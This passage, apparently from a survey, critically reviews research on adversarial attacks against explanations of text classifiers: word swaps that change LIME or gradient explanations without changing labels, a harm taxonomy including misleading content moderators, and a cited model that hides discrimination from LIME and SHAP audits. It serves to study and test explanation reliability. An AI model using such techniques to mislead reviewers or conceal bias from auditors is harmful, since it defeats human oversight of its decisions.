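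In some examples the meaning plainly survives, so the objection does not apply to them. One is the earlier change from "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key". In another, XAIFooler replaced "gets worse" with "becomes worse" and "regularly" with "consistently" in a patient's description of a rash and joint pain. The predicted disease stayed the same, but "joint" fell from third place in LIME's explanation to eleventh. Burger and Walter's genetic search changed "feeling really sick" to "feeling truly sick" and reduced the similarity to 49%. The lowest similarity for unchanged symptom descriptions in the 2023 tests was 73%, so if the measurements are comparable, sampling alone is unlikely to account for that result. Swaps that preserve the meaning can therefore change an explanation substantially. But the published averages also include swaps that alter the meaning, so they probably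 overstate the effect of a rewording that a careful reader would accept.

### Who would gain from such an attack

Attacking the explanation is only worthwhile if somebody reads it. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* therefore classifies attacks by what a human observer sees and knows. For attacks that leave a correct prediction in place, it describes three ways to cause harm:

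- Give people bad advice. A bank correctly refuses a loan, but a false explanation leads the applicant to fix the wrong problem, or a correct diagnosis comes with a reason that suggests the wrong treatment.
- Discredit the model, for example by making a refusal appear to depend on the applicant's race or religion.
- Hide a real bias behind respectable reasons.

How easily an attacker can pass off a misleading explanation depends on how well the reader knows the subject. A reader with no knowledge of it may accept any explanation. An expert would notice one that is plainly wrong, so the attacker has to exploit the ambiguity of language, since a text often supports several reasonable explanations. According to the taxonomy, there is no point in attacking explanations where a system acts without human review, as in mass content filtering, and the attacker would target the label instead.

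Content moderation with human reviewers is the most developed case for text. Burger and colleagues ran XAIFooler on 300 tweets that a classifier had labeled hate speech. Every tweet kept its label, and 78% of the words ranked in the top two stayed there. In one tweet about liberals and Israeli Jews, "thinking" rose from fifth place to first, above "liberals". A moderator who saw "thinking" listed as the main reason might conclude that the classifier was wrong and let the tweet through.

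The example is weaker than it looks, partly because the attack replaced "think" with "thinking", a word that already occurred in the tweet. LIME removes all copies of a word together, so both occurrences then shared one score. "Liberals" dropped only to second place, where a moderator would still see it. Burger and colleagues did not test whether real moderators would decide differently, or report how much LIME's explanations of these tweets vary without an attack. Someone posting a hateful tweet would also gain more from a prediction attack, which avoids the review altogether, so changing the explanation makes sense mainly when they can't flip the label.

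In the loan example, the applicant has no reason to sabotage the explanation of their own refusal. The lender might, but it controls the model, so altering the model would be simpler than altering the text. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work in which researchers built a model that discriminates on real data but appears fair in LIME and SHAP explanations, because it behaves differently on the artificial inputs these methods create. A test with reworded inputs might not reveal this kind of manipulation.

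The computation required is another obstacle. XAIFooler took about eight minutes per symptom description with RoBERTa on one graphics card, and each LIME explanation of an IMDB review needed 4,500 calls to the model. An operator could notice that many queries. The ready-made lists of swaps avoid this computation but have a weaker effect and produce odd sentences.

None of these papers reports an explanation attack used outside an experiment. The harms in the taxonomy are hypothetical, and Burger and colleagues mention malicious use only as a possibility. For now, the attacks matter mostly as tests of how far an explanation can be trusted.

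## Is the model unstable, or the method that explains it?

When a reworded review keeps its label but its top word changes from "clever" to "cinema", as with model B, there are at least three possible reasons:

- The model changed. It relied on "clever" in the original and on "cinema" in the copy.
- The method misreported. The model worked the same way on both reviews, and at least one explanation is wrong.
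- The evidence is redundant. Either word is enough to support the label, so both explanations are acceptable but incomplete.

In principle, one can tell these apart by deleting words from both reviews and watching the model's score for "positive":

| Reason | Original review | Reworded review |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed | Deleting "clever" has the larger effect | Deleting "cinema" has the larger effect |
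| The method misreported | One of the words has the larger effect | The same word, or its synonym, still has the larger effect |
| The evidence is redundant | Deleting one word has little effect, deleting both has a large one | The same pattern |

The reasons can also combine. In the earlier two-word example, redundancy is what allowed a different word to take over.

### Do similar texts need similar reasons?

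Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that earlier tests of whether an explanation is faithful relied on unstated assumptions. One of these is the "prediction assumption", that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Ivankay and colleagues treat the changes in explanation that their attacks produce as violations of the assumption.

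Chen and Ji conclude the opposite from the same kind of result. They set aside the reliability of the explanation method and infer that the model's reasoning changed. But an explanation discrepancy shows only that the prediction assumption and the faithfulness of the method can't both hold for that pair of texts, not which one failed.

Jacovi and Goldberg left the debate about the assumption's validity to later work. They thought it unproductive to keep looking for counterexamples to faithfulness, because any explanation simplifies the model and so will always be wrong for some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of the input space.

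### A model that shows which words it used

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a changed explanation does not show that the explanation method is bad. If rewording a text changes the model's reasoning, a faithful method must give a different explanation, and a stability test will then penalise a correct result. They add that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. With only two labels, a model that reasoned at random would give the same answer half the time.

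To show that reasoning can change, Ju and colleagues built a model that needs no explanation method. One network selects a few words, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. On SST-2, the model selected about 20% of the words and got 85.6% of the labels right. They then used TextFooler's word swaps, but searched for those that would change the selection as much as possible without changing the label. They measured the overlap between the old and new selections with the F1 score, which is 1 when the selections are identical and 0 when they share no words, counting synonyms as the same word.

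The average overlap was 0.32 after the attack had changed 10% of the words, and 0.18 after it had changed 20%. Changing 10% of the words was enough to produce a selection with no words in common with the original for 31.8% of the sentences, and changing 20% was enough for 50.5%. Two random selections of a fifth of the words would have an overlap of about 0.2, so in the worst cases the search found, the original selection predicted the new one no better than chance.

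This is good evidence that a model can keep its label while using different words, but it doesn't show how often ordinary classifiers do so. The selecting network reads the whole text, so its choice of words may depend on information that the selected words don't contain. People also judge that many of TextFooler's swaps change the meaning of the text, which may justify a new selection. The second network reached the same label from two different sets of words, which could also happen if the text contains redundant evidence for that label.

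Other models of this type have the same weakness. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes an attack that inserts a short trigger into the text, changing the selected words but not the prediction. Using BERT, or training the model on words that people had marked as important, made the selections easier to manipulate. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that models supposed to be interpretable by design need the same faithfulness tests as any other model.

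### Adding noise to the output instead of the input

Later in 2022, Chen and Ji took up the question they had set aside. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, point out that a change to the text passes through both the model and the explanation method, so either could cause the discrepancy. To take the model out of the comparison, they left the text alone and added random noise to the model's output probabilities before the explanation method used them. For a label $y_k$, the noisy probability is

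$$\tilde P(y_k \mid x) = \frac{P(y_k \mid x) + \varepsilon_k}{1 + \sum_i \varepsilon_i},$$

where the $\varepsilon$ terms are the noise and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If the explanations still changed, the method would be at fault. For comparison, the experiment also added noise to the word embeddings, which does pass through the model.

Tang and colleagues tested a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on the datasets IMDB, SST-2, AG News and TREC (questions sorted by type). They explained the predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and a sampling approximation of Shapley values. They used four levels of noise, with variances from 0.05 to 0.2 for the embeddings and from 0.25 to 1 for the probabilities. They chose these values so that both kinds of noise would leave the model with similar accuracy at each level.

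The paper compared the explanations by Kendall's rank correlation and by the overlap of their top five words. Noise in the embeddings lowered the rank correlation, and more noise lowered it further. Noise in the probabilities affected neither measure at any level. The pattern was similar for all three explanation methods, and the paper concludes that the model is probably the main source of fragile explanations.

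However, the probability result may follow from arithmetic. All three methods query the model on many shortened copies of the text, and the paper doesn't specify whether each copy received its own noise. If all the copies received the same noise, each label's probability shifts by the same amount and is divided by the same number in every copy. The shift cancels when the method compares copies, and the division rescales every word's score equally. As long as the divisor is positive, the word ranking can't change, regardless of the method's quality.

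Adding separate noise to each copy would test the method, but it should have had a visible effect. With the 200 copies LIME used here, noise with a variance of 1 would add an error of roughly 0.14 to each word's score, ignoring the rescaling. The scores of 20 words together account for a change in probability of at most 1, or 0.05 per word on average, so errors of 0.14 would scramble the ranking. Nothing changed, which suggests that the noise was the same for all copies. If so, the experiment could not have found a fault in the method.

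Tang and colleagues give a separate argument for LIME's stability. LIME solves a system of linear equations, whose condition number limits how much it can magnify errors. With a condition number of 6, a 5% error in the model's outputs can become an error of up to about 30% in the word scores. In 500 simulations with 20-word texts, the condition number was always between 5 and 7, and for texts of up to 40 words it was mostly below 13. The paper takes a condition number of 30 as the limit for a stable system. But the IMDB texts in the main experiment had up to 250 words. For texts that long, 200 copies would give LIME fewer equations than unknown scores, a case the simulations didn't cover.

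The half of the experiment that added noise to the embeddings is also limited, because noisy embeddings are a poor substitute for synonym swaps. By the paper's own reasoning, this noise passes through both the model and the explanation method, so the results can't show which of them changed. The experiment also left out gradient saliency and integrated gradients, which many of the attacks target.

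### Evidence that the method contributes

Burger and colleagues kept the model and the text fixed and changed only the number of random copies. LIME's explanations still varied, so the model can't be responsible for that variation. They did not determine which part of LIME is responsible, but the effect was greatest with few copies, and Tang and colleagues used far fewer than the default of 5,000. The noise experiment probably wouldn't detect this variation, because redrawing the copies would lower agreement at every noise level, including zero, leaving the line flat.

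Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, isolated the method's contribution in a different way. They trained ten copies each of BERT and the newer ModernBERT, from different random starts, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as periods and commas. The labels were random, so there was nothing to learn and no position or symbol should have received more credit than another. They then recorded which token each of six explanation methods ranked first.

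On ModernBERT, gradient saliency's rankings were strongly biased towards the start of the sequence, while those from integrated gradients were more even across positions but tended to place periods above commas. If the model were the only source of these biases, all six methods would show the same ones for the same model. They didn't, so at least some methods add biases of their own. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, which is some reason to distrust an outlier.

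Elsewhere the same group of models changes its stability ranking with the method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks on chest X-rays and compared each network's explanations at an early and a late stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table gives the average overlap between the early and late explanations:

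| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by one explanation method and DenseNet201 by the other. The top two networks swap places, but ResNet50V2 is last by both methods, so this is not the complete reversal the paper describes. The model therefore matters as well as the method. The study changed the network rather than the input, and there is no equivalent test for text here. Still, anyone who reports that one text classifier has steadier explanations than another should check the claim with a second method.

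Theory also suggests that the model and the explanation method jointly cause instability. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on how much Shapley values can change. It is similar to Lin and colleagues' limit, but applies to models whose output may change abruptly in rare cases. In their experiments, training the model to be smoother made its explanations more stable, even though the method stayed the same. The model is therefore one cause of instability, but this doesn't show that a particular change in the explanation is accurate.

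### Two models, one text

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, kept the text fixed and changed the model. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each twice on each of four datasets. The two classifiers in each pair differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained encoder, which turns text into vectors. Each pair gave the same label for 88% to 98% of the texts.

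For texts with the same label, Zafar and colleagues compared the top quarter of the words using the Jaccard index. They also compared a trained model with an untrained one, which had the same encoder but random values in the layers on top. The averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset were:

| Explanation method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 68% | 69% |
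| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random selections of a quarter of the words would score about 14%. An SST-2 sentence has 19 words on average, so its top quarter is about five words, and replacing one of them lowers the index to 67%. Two trained models therefore typically differ by about one word in five, though some pairs differ much more. For example, two models both labelled a sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" positive, but their top words had only "at" and "yarn" in common. The top words for one also included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", while the other's included "heart", "suspense" and two fragments of "deftly".

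Jacovi and Goldberg describe a second assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. If this is true, these differences come from the explanation method. But two models can agree on nearly all labels and still compute different functions. Integrated gradients depends only on the function from inputs to outputs, so two models with identical outputs for every possible input would have identical scores. The scores differ, so the two models must compute different functions, though the functions may differ only at points between real words.

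The comparison with untrained models is more damaging to the gradient methods. Gradient saliency's top words for a trained model overlapped as much with an untrained model's as with another trained model's. This suggests that its scores mostly reflect the shared encoder rather than what the model learned about the task. Kernel SHAP does respond to training, since its overlap fell from 65% between trained models to 29% with an untrained one. However, it samples at random, and the study doesn't report how much its scores vary when the model stays the same, so some of the difference between two trained models may be sampling error.

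*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this problem "explanatory multiplicity". It notes that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory explanations of the same input, so an explanation depends partly on which model training happened to produce.

### When both explanations are right

Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as one cause of their results. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that redundancy makes some of this instability unavoidable. They consider a ranking of features by importance and ask for three properties:

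- Faithful: the ranking reflects what the model does.
- Stable: retraining the model doesn't change the ranking.
- Complete: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

The proof starts with two features that carry the same information, so that one good model relies more on "clever" and another equally good model relies more on "cinema". A faithful and complete ranking must put "clever" first for one model and "cinema" first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, so no ranking can be faithful, complete and stable. When two features are fully interchangeable, retraining reverses their order half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

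One way to avoid this problem is to allow ties. Caraker and colleagues average the explanations of many separately trained models, so that interchangeable features rank equally. With at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of the rankings flip. But the averaged explanation describes a group of models, not the single model that made a prediction. The theorem is about retraining rather than rewording, so it doesn't prove that word swaps must change an explanation.

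But something similar can happen within one model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) discusses minimal sufficient subsets, which are sets of words that are enough for a prediction, but only if no word is removed. A single prediction can have several. For example, "tastes" and "good" might form one set, and "tastes" and "refreshing" another. Many methods return only one set. If a rewording makes such a method switch between them, both explanations can be correct, and an explanation that listed both sets would not have changed.

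The texts that researchers use to test explanations are often redundant. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) examined passages that people had marked as the reasons for a label. In film reviews, these passages still supported the label after some of their words were removed. On tasks that check one statement against another, such as fact-checking, the support disappeared sooner. Harmless switching between explanations should therefore be more common in sentiment analysis, the task behind much of the evidence on explanation attacks.

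The results of Ju and colleagues don't clearly support this. They also tested MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Their model selected 40% of the words, and the overlap after the attack was between 0.37 and 0.52, close to the 0.4 expected by chance. Relative to chance, the selections were no more stable than on SST-2, although the different settings make the two tasks hard to compare.

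### Deleting the credited words

Deleting words is a more direct test. Sarpong and Commey describe two common scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after deleting the top words, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words. If the evidence is redundant, both drops should be small, because the top words and the remaining words are each enough to support the label.

Zafar and colleagues replaced words with an "unknown word" symbol, starting with those an explanation method ranked most important, until the label flipped. For BERT on IMDB, this took 10% of the words with Kernel SHAP's ranking, 39% with integrated gradients, 46% with gradient saliency and 58% with a random order. By this test, Kernel SHAP's top words affect the label much more than those of the gradient methods. But Kernel SHAP also used the "unknown word" symbol to calculate its scores, so the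 test favoured it.

Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods on SST-2 and showed that this kind of advantage can decide which one wins. Leave-one-out, which scores each word by deleting it, won when the test deleted the top words. A method that uses BERT's suggestions won when the test replaced the top words with BERT's suggestions, and a method that blanks out words won when the test blanked out the unimportant words. Ju and colleagues argue that a deletion test measures how similar two explanation methods are rather than how faithful either one is.

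In large language models, too, the choice of test can reverse which explanation of a single model seems better. *ICE* (2026) compares deleting words with replacing them with text retrieved from elsewhere. For Llama 3.2 on an inference task, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement, while gradient scores rose to 83.4% with replacement.

Deletion can also produce text that the model would rarely receive. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measured how often edited news items were less probable than 99% of the originals. For a version of the language model Gemma trained to follow instructions, this happened in 12% to 60% of cases when words were deleted, depending on the explanation method, and in 86% to 98% when they were masked. When another language model rewrote the credited words instead, the figure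 fell to between 4.5% and 6.4%. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, the figure stayed below 4% even with deletion.

Comparing deletion scores between models is also risky. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that the scores differ between models, and change after adversarial training, without a clear pattern. The table at the start of this section avoids part of this problem because it compares two versions of a text using the same model and the same way of deleting words. These deletion studies evaluate explanation methods, and their results don't show which row of the table fits the texts that explanation attacks produce.

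### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to check whether the model's internal computation changed. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change when the model takes a different route to the same label. In a small network trained on artificial data, they found slightly altered inputs that kept their label although their internal representations looked like those of the other class. They therefore proposed dividing the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the representation:

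$$\mathrm{RRS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x} \right\|}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{h_x - h_{x'}}{h_x} \right\|, \epsilon \right)},$$

where $x'$ is a nearby input with the same label, $e$ is the explanation, $h$ is the internal representation and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high value means that the explanation changed much more than the model's internals did, which points to the method. They tested the measure on tables of personal data, such as credit records, and found no method completely stable. One weakness of the measure is that a representation can change in ways that have no bearing on the prediction, which would make an unreliable explanation look justified.

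More recent work traces circuits, which are the components of a network, and the connections between them, that produce a particular output. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits in two language models that rate sentences, for example for grammar, then traced them again after rewording the instructions. The original and new circuits always shared more than 45% of their combined components (the Jaccard index), or about 62% of each circuit if the two were the same size, but some of the connections changed. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits of up to 500 connections for different phrasings of one query, and 66 connections appeared in all of them.

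These results suggest that rewording a prompt changes only part of the model's computation, so whether the model changed may be a matter of degree. But both studies reworded whole prompts instead of swapping a few words, and circuit tracing is itself an explanation method. Attributing the differences to the model would also require knowing how much a traced circuit varies when the prompt stays the same.

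## Do changed reasons reveal a weakness in the predictions?

Even when a model really does switch to different reasons, the switch may be harmless, because the new reasons can be as good as the old ones. Chen and Ji think it usually isn't. In their view, an explanation discrepancy reveals a weakness that an attacker can exploit in some other text. Their argument has four steps:

1. The explanation changes after a word swap because the model gives a word and its synonym different importance.
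2. The model therefore got the reworded text right by relying on something else, such as a neutral word.
3. In another text, where nothing else supports the right label, the same synonym will lead to a wrong one.
4. Models whose explanations change more are therefore easier to attack.

Step 1 assumes that the explanation method is faithful. Steps 2 and 3 are based on examples. The imaginary model B goes through both steps, but no real network in the paper does. For the LSTM in the "treat" and "cure" example, Chen and Ji don't report what happened with "cure" in other sentences. A convolutional network (CNN), which reads a text in short runs of words, gave "bad" and "wicked" scores of opposite sign and labelled "a very wicked sign" positive. This is a failure on a synonym, but no earlier discrepancy predicted it.

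Step 2 also has a gap. If the credit moves from "clever" to "funny", the model can draw on a second relevant word, which should make its prediction harder to flip. Most measures of discrepancy don't distinguish this case from a move to "cinema". The earlier two-word model showed that a discrepancy can occur even when the prediction is hard to flip.

Only step 4 comes with enough data to test it.

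### Sturdier predictions without steadier explanations

Chen and Ji trained an LSTM, a CNN, BERT and its newer variant DeBERTa on four datasets, each once in the ordinary way and once with adversarial training. For adversarial training, they attacked the model, added the attacked texts to the training data with their correct labels, and trained again, repeating this cycle three to five times. They then attacked the test texts and used Kendall's correlation to compare the integrated gradients of each text with those of its attacked version. If step 4 is right, a model that becomes harder to attack should usually have steadier explanations too.

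These are six of the 16 results for the TextFooler attack. The first number in each cell is for ordinary training and the second for adversarial training.

| Network and texts | After-attack accuracy | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.16% → 29.18% | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| LSTM, TREC | 44.40% → 51.20% | 0.62 → 0.51 |
| BERT, IMDB | 3.84% → 23.28% | 0.38 → 0.34 |
| BERT, AG News | 11.84% → 30.67% | 0.39 → 0.25 |
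| DeBERTa, IMDB | 2.82% → 8.38% | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| DeBERTa, AG News | 12.12% → 25.70% | 0.60 → 0.61 |

After-attack accuracy rose in all 16 cases, while the correlation between explanations rose in eight, stayed the same in three and fell in five. The sizes of the two changes were practically unrelated (Pearson correlation of about −0.12). With the PWWS attack, accuracy again rose every time, while the explanations became steadier in six cases and less steady in seven.

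The direction depended on the kind of network. Counting both attacks together gives 16 comparisons in each row:

| Networks | Explanation method | Correlation rose | No change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and CNN | Integrated gradients | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| LSTM and CNN | LIME | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| BERT and DeBERTa | Integrated gradients | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| BERT and DeBERTa | LIME | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Adversarial training therefore tended to make explanations more stable for the two older networks and less stable for the two transformers. Chen and Ji ran each setting only once, and many of the differences are just 0.01 or 0.02, so any single comparison is weak evidence. But the same split appears with two very different explanation methods, so it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.

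The large fall for BERT on AG News is less certain than the general pattern. With LIME, the correlation there was 0.07 both before and after adversarial training. A value so close to zero could not have fallen much, and the paper doesn't report how much LIME's explanations vary on unchanged text.

Chen and Ji's argument is mainly about attacks not used in training, so they also ran six other attacks on the SST-2 models trained on TextFooler's texts. BERT and DeBERTa, whose explanations had become slightly less steady, did better than their ordinary versions against all six. The CNN's explanations had become steadier (from 0.46 to 0.52), yet it did worse against four of the six, and against one of these its accuracy fell from 20.3% to 16.4%. The LSTM's explanations had also become steadier, and it did better against four attacks and worse against two. Many of these differences are about one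 percentage point and could be due to chance. Still, they count against step 4.

Comparisons between architectures are even less informative. On IMDB, ordinary DeBERTa had the steadiest integrated gradients of the four networks, with a correlation of 0.71, but classified only 2.82% of the attacked reviews correctly. BERT's were the least steady, at 0.38, but it had the highest after-attack accuracy, at 3.84%. The order changes with LIME, where the correlation was 0.17 for DeBERTa and 0.44 for the CNN. A difference in stability between two architectures may therefore depend more on how the explanation method suits each network than on how easily someone can attack it.

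### Most of these pairs had changed their label

The vulnerability argument concerns pairs of texts that get the same label, but Chen and Ji averaged over all test texts and their attacked versions. Ordinary DeBERTa classified 93.80% of the original IMDB reviews correctly but only 2.82% after the attack, so TextFooler flipped the label on 97% of the reviews the model had got right. The correlation of 0.71 therefore comes almost entirely from pairs with different predicted labels.

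Explanations can stay this similar when the label changes. One reason is that Chen and Ji compare the explanations for "positive" before and after the attack, do the same for "negative", and average the results. Another reason is that Kendall's correlation depends only on how the words rank by score. Suppose three words have scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for "positive", and the model chooses that label whenever the total is above zero. If an attack lowers each score by 1.2, the total falls from 3.0 to −0.6 and the label flips, but the ranking stays the same, so the correlation is 1.

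Mixing flipped and unflipped pairs also makes the effect of adversarial training hard to interpret. On AG News, TextFooler flipped 87% of ordinary BERT's correct predictions and 66% of the adversarially trained version's. Suppose, for illustration, that explanations have a correlation of 0.3 in flipped pairs and 0.6 in unflipped pairs for both models. The average would then rise from 0.34 to 0.40 only because fewer labels flipped. The measured average fell instead, so if flipped pairs do have less similar explanations, explanations must have become less similar within at least one of the two groups, but we can't tell which from the table.

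Reporting same-label pairs separately solves the problem. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for everyday edits such as typos, deleted words and reordered words. The top word of BERT's explanations changed in 47.5% of all pairs and in 47.1% of those with the same label. For RoBERTa, both figures were 46.5%. Separating the pairs made little difference here, but it could matter far more with prediction attacks, which, unlike these edits, are designed to flip labels. The study did not test whether the texts with changed explanations were easier to attack afterwards.

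*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* avoids the mixing, because its attack leaves the label unchanged. The adversarially trained BERT had the least stable explanations of its three models, and the difference was largest on AG News. With fewer than 10% of the words changed, the rank correlations for integrated gradients were:

| Model | Random swaps | Explanation attack |
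|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Random swaps changed this BERT model's explanations more than a deliberate attack changed those of the other two models. Yet BERT's predictions held up better than DistilBERT's. After four swaps, BERT's average confidence in the correct label had fallen from 0.97 to 0.91, while DistilBERT's had fallen from 0.98 to 0.82.

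However, Sinha and colleagues did not test a BERT trained without adversarial examples, so the architecture, rather than the training, may explain their result. Chen and Ji did train the same architecture both with and without them, but they mixed pairs where the prediction flipped with pairs where it didn't. The two studies' results point in the same direction for BERT on AG News, but the studies are not fully independent, because Chen and Ji also co-wrote the paper with Sinha and the training recipes were similar. Together they are reasonable evidence that adversarial training doesn't reliably make BERT's explanations more stable, and weaker evidence that it makes them less stable.

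### What a flipped label proves about the explanation

The strongest formal link between predictions and explanations comes from image classification. Let $f_y(x)$ be a model's score for label $y$ on input $x$, and let $I(x, y)$ be the explanation of that score. Boopathy and colleagues assume that the explanation's numbers add up to the score. If an attack changes $x$ to $x'$, the score for the original label $y$ can then fall by no more than the total change in its explanation, and the score for the new label $y'$ can rise by no more than the total change in its own:

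$$f_y(x) - f_y(x') \le \|I(x,y) - I(x',y)\|_1, \qquad f_{y'}(x') - f_{y'}(x) \le \|I(x',y') - I(x,y')\|_1.$$

For the label to flip, the score for $y'$ must reach the score for $y$, so the fall in one and the rise in the other must add up to at least the original gap. Their average must therefore be at least half the gap, which is the limit mentioned earlier. If the scores start at 5 and 1, the gap is 4 and the average change must be at least 2. The limit is fairly tight, since on two image datasets the median change in the explanations was only about a fifth larger than the median limit.

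The theorem shows that a flipped label implies a changed explanation. The vulnerability argument relies on the converse, which doesn't follow. The theorem does guarantee that if no allowed change to an input can move the two explanations by as much as half the gap, no allowed change can flip the label. If even one rewording moves the explanations a lot, the guarantee doesn't apply to that text, but this doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

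Experiments by Boopathy and colleagues suggest that it matters which explanations are stable. They trained image classifiers to keep their explanations stable, without directly training them to label attacked images correctly. One version penalised changes only in the explanation of the correct label, while another also penalised changes in the explanations of rival labels. The table shows results for small networks that recognise handwritten digits, tested on 200 images. The explanation attack did not change the predicted label, and the last column compares the explanations of the correct label before and after the attack.

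| Training | Correct after a prediction attack | Rank correlation after an explanation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | −0.09 |
| Adversarial training | 89% | 0.86 |
| Steady explanation, correct label only | 12.5% | 0.69 |
| Steady explanations, correct and rival labels | 79% | 0.91 |

Stabilizing the explanations of both the correct label and competing labels made the predictions much harder to attack, which is the best experimental support for a link between unstable explanations and vulnerable predictions. But stabilizing only the correct label's explanation still left 87.5% of the images misclassified, even though it raised the correlation from −0.09 to 0.69. On colour photographs, this narrower method did no better than ordinary training against an attack as strong as the one used in training.

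Explanation attacks on text usually compare explanations for only the predicted label. This may be enough for a classifier with two labels, because their probabilities add up to 1. Any evidence for "positive" is then equal evidence against "negative", and methods such as integrated gradients give the two labels scores of equal size and opposite sign when they explain probabilities. With four news topics, however, the explanation for the predicted topic can stay stable while another topic becomes more probable. For such tasks, a better search for weaknesses would also compare explanations for the second most probable label.

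### More images, and a disagreement

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, propose a reason unstable explanations could be dangerous. A gradient explanation points in the direction that raises the label's score fastest. The simplest prediction attack takes one step in the opposite direction, which lowers the score fastest. If the explanation changes from one nearby image to the next, the best direction for an attack changes too. A model trained to resist one attack could therefore still be open to others.

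The argument makes it plausible that several directions of attack exist, but not that any of them reaches another label within the allowed distance. A model's confidence in a label can be so high that no small change to the input flips the label, even though the gradient changes direction sharply. The mechanism is also harder to apply to text, where an attacker can't simply follow the gradient.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that explanations should have, concludes that all findings in the literature link the robustness of explanations to that of the model. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024), Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two. They added a term to adversarial training that either penalised or rewarded changes in the explanation under random noise. For a small network trained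 on colour photographs, the two versions had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images and under attack (35.3% and 34.9% under attack). Chen and colleagues then attacked the explanations, trying to make each photograph's explanation match that of another photograph. After this attack, the explanations were still 1.3 units from their targets in the first version and 7.6 in the second, which they count as a sixfold difference in explanation robustness.

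The distances were already 3.6 and 19.0 units before the attack, so the attack removed 64% of the distance in one network and 60% in the other. By this relative measure, the two networks were about equally easy to manipulate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the starting distances. The experiment shows that training can greatly change the distances between explanations without changing after-attack accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that resistance to manipulation is independent of resistance to misclassification.

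Adversarial training often improves explanations along with predictions for images, but apparently not for BERT. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) offers a possible reason. Adversarially trained image classifiers tend to rely on patterns that people can recognise, but in other kinds of data robust features don't correspond to human-recognisable patterns in the same way, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) linked robustness to how closely an explanation resembles the image. That result doesn't help decide whether a changed explanation is a warning, because it concerns resemblance rather than stability.

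### Explanations as an alarm

If changed reasons go with weak predictions, explanations might help to detect attacks. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, built a detector that needs only the suspicious text and not the original:

1. Rank the words by importance, for example with gradient saliency.
2. Mask each of the top 20 words in turn and measure how far the model's internal representation of the text moves.
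3. Give the importance and movement scores to a small neural network trained to recognise attacked texts.

In the paper's example, an attack changes "awful" to "terrible". Masking "terrible" moves the representation by 0.028, twice as far as masking "awful" in the original text. Across 18 combinations of dataset, attack and model, masking words selected by gradient saliency moved the representations of attacked texts 1.93 times as far, on average, as those of normal texts.

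But when the words were picked at random, the ratio was still 1.88. Nearly all the extra sensitivity is therefore a property of the whole text rather than of the words the explanation marks as important. The explanation was still useful for choosing which words the network should examine. For RoBERTa on AG News, choosing words by gradient saliency instead of at random raised the accuracy of detecting TextFooler's texts from 77.5% to 88.7%.

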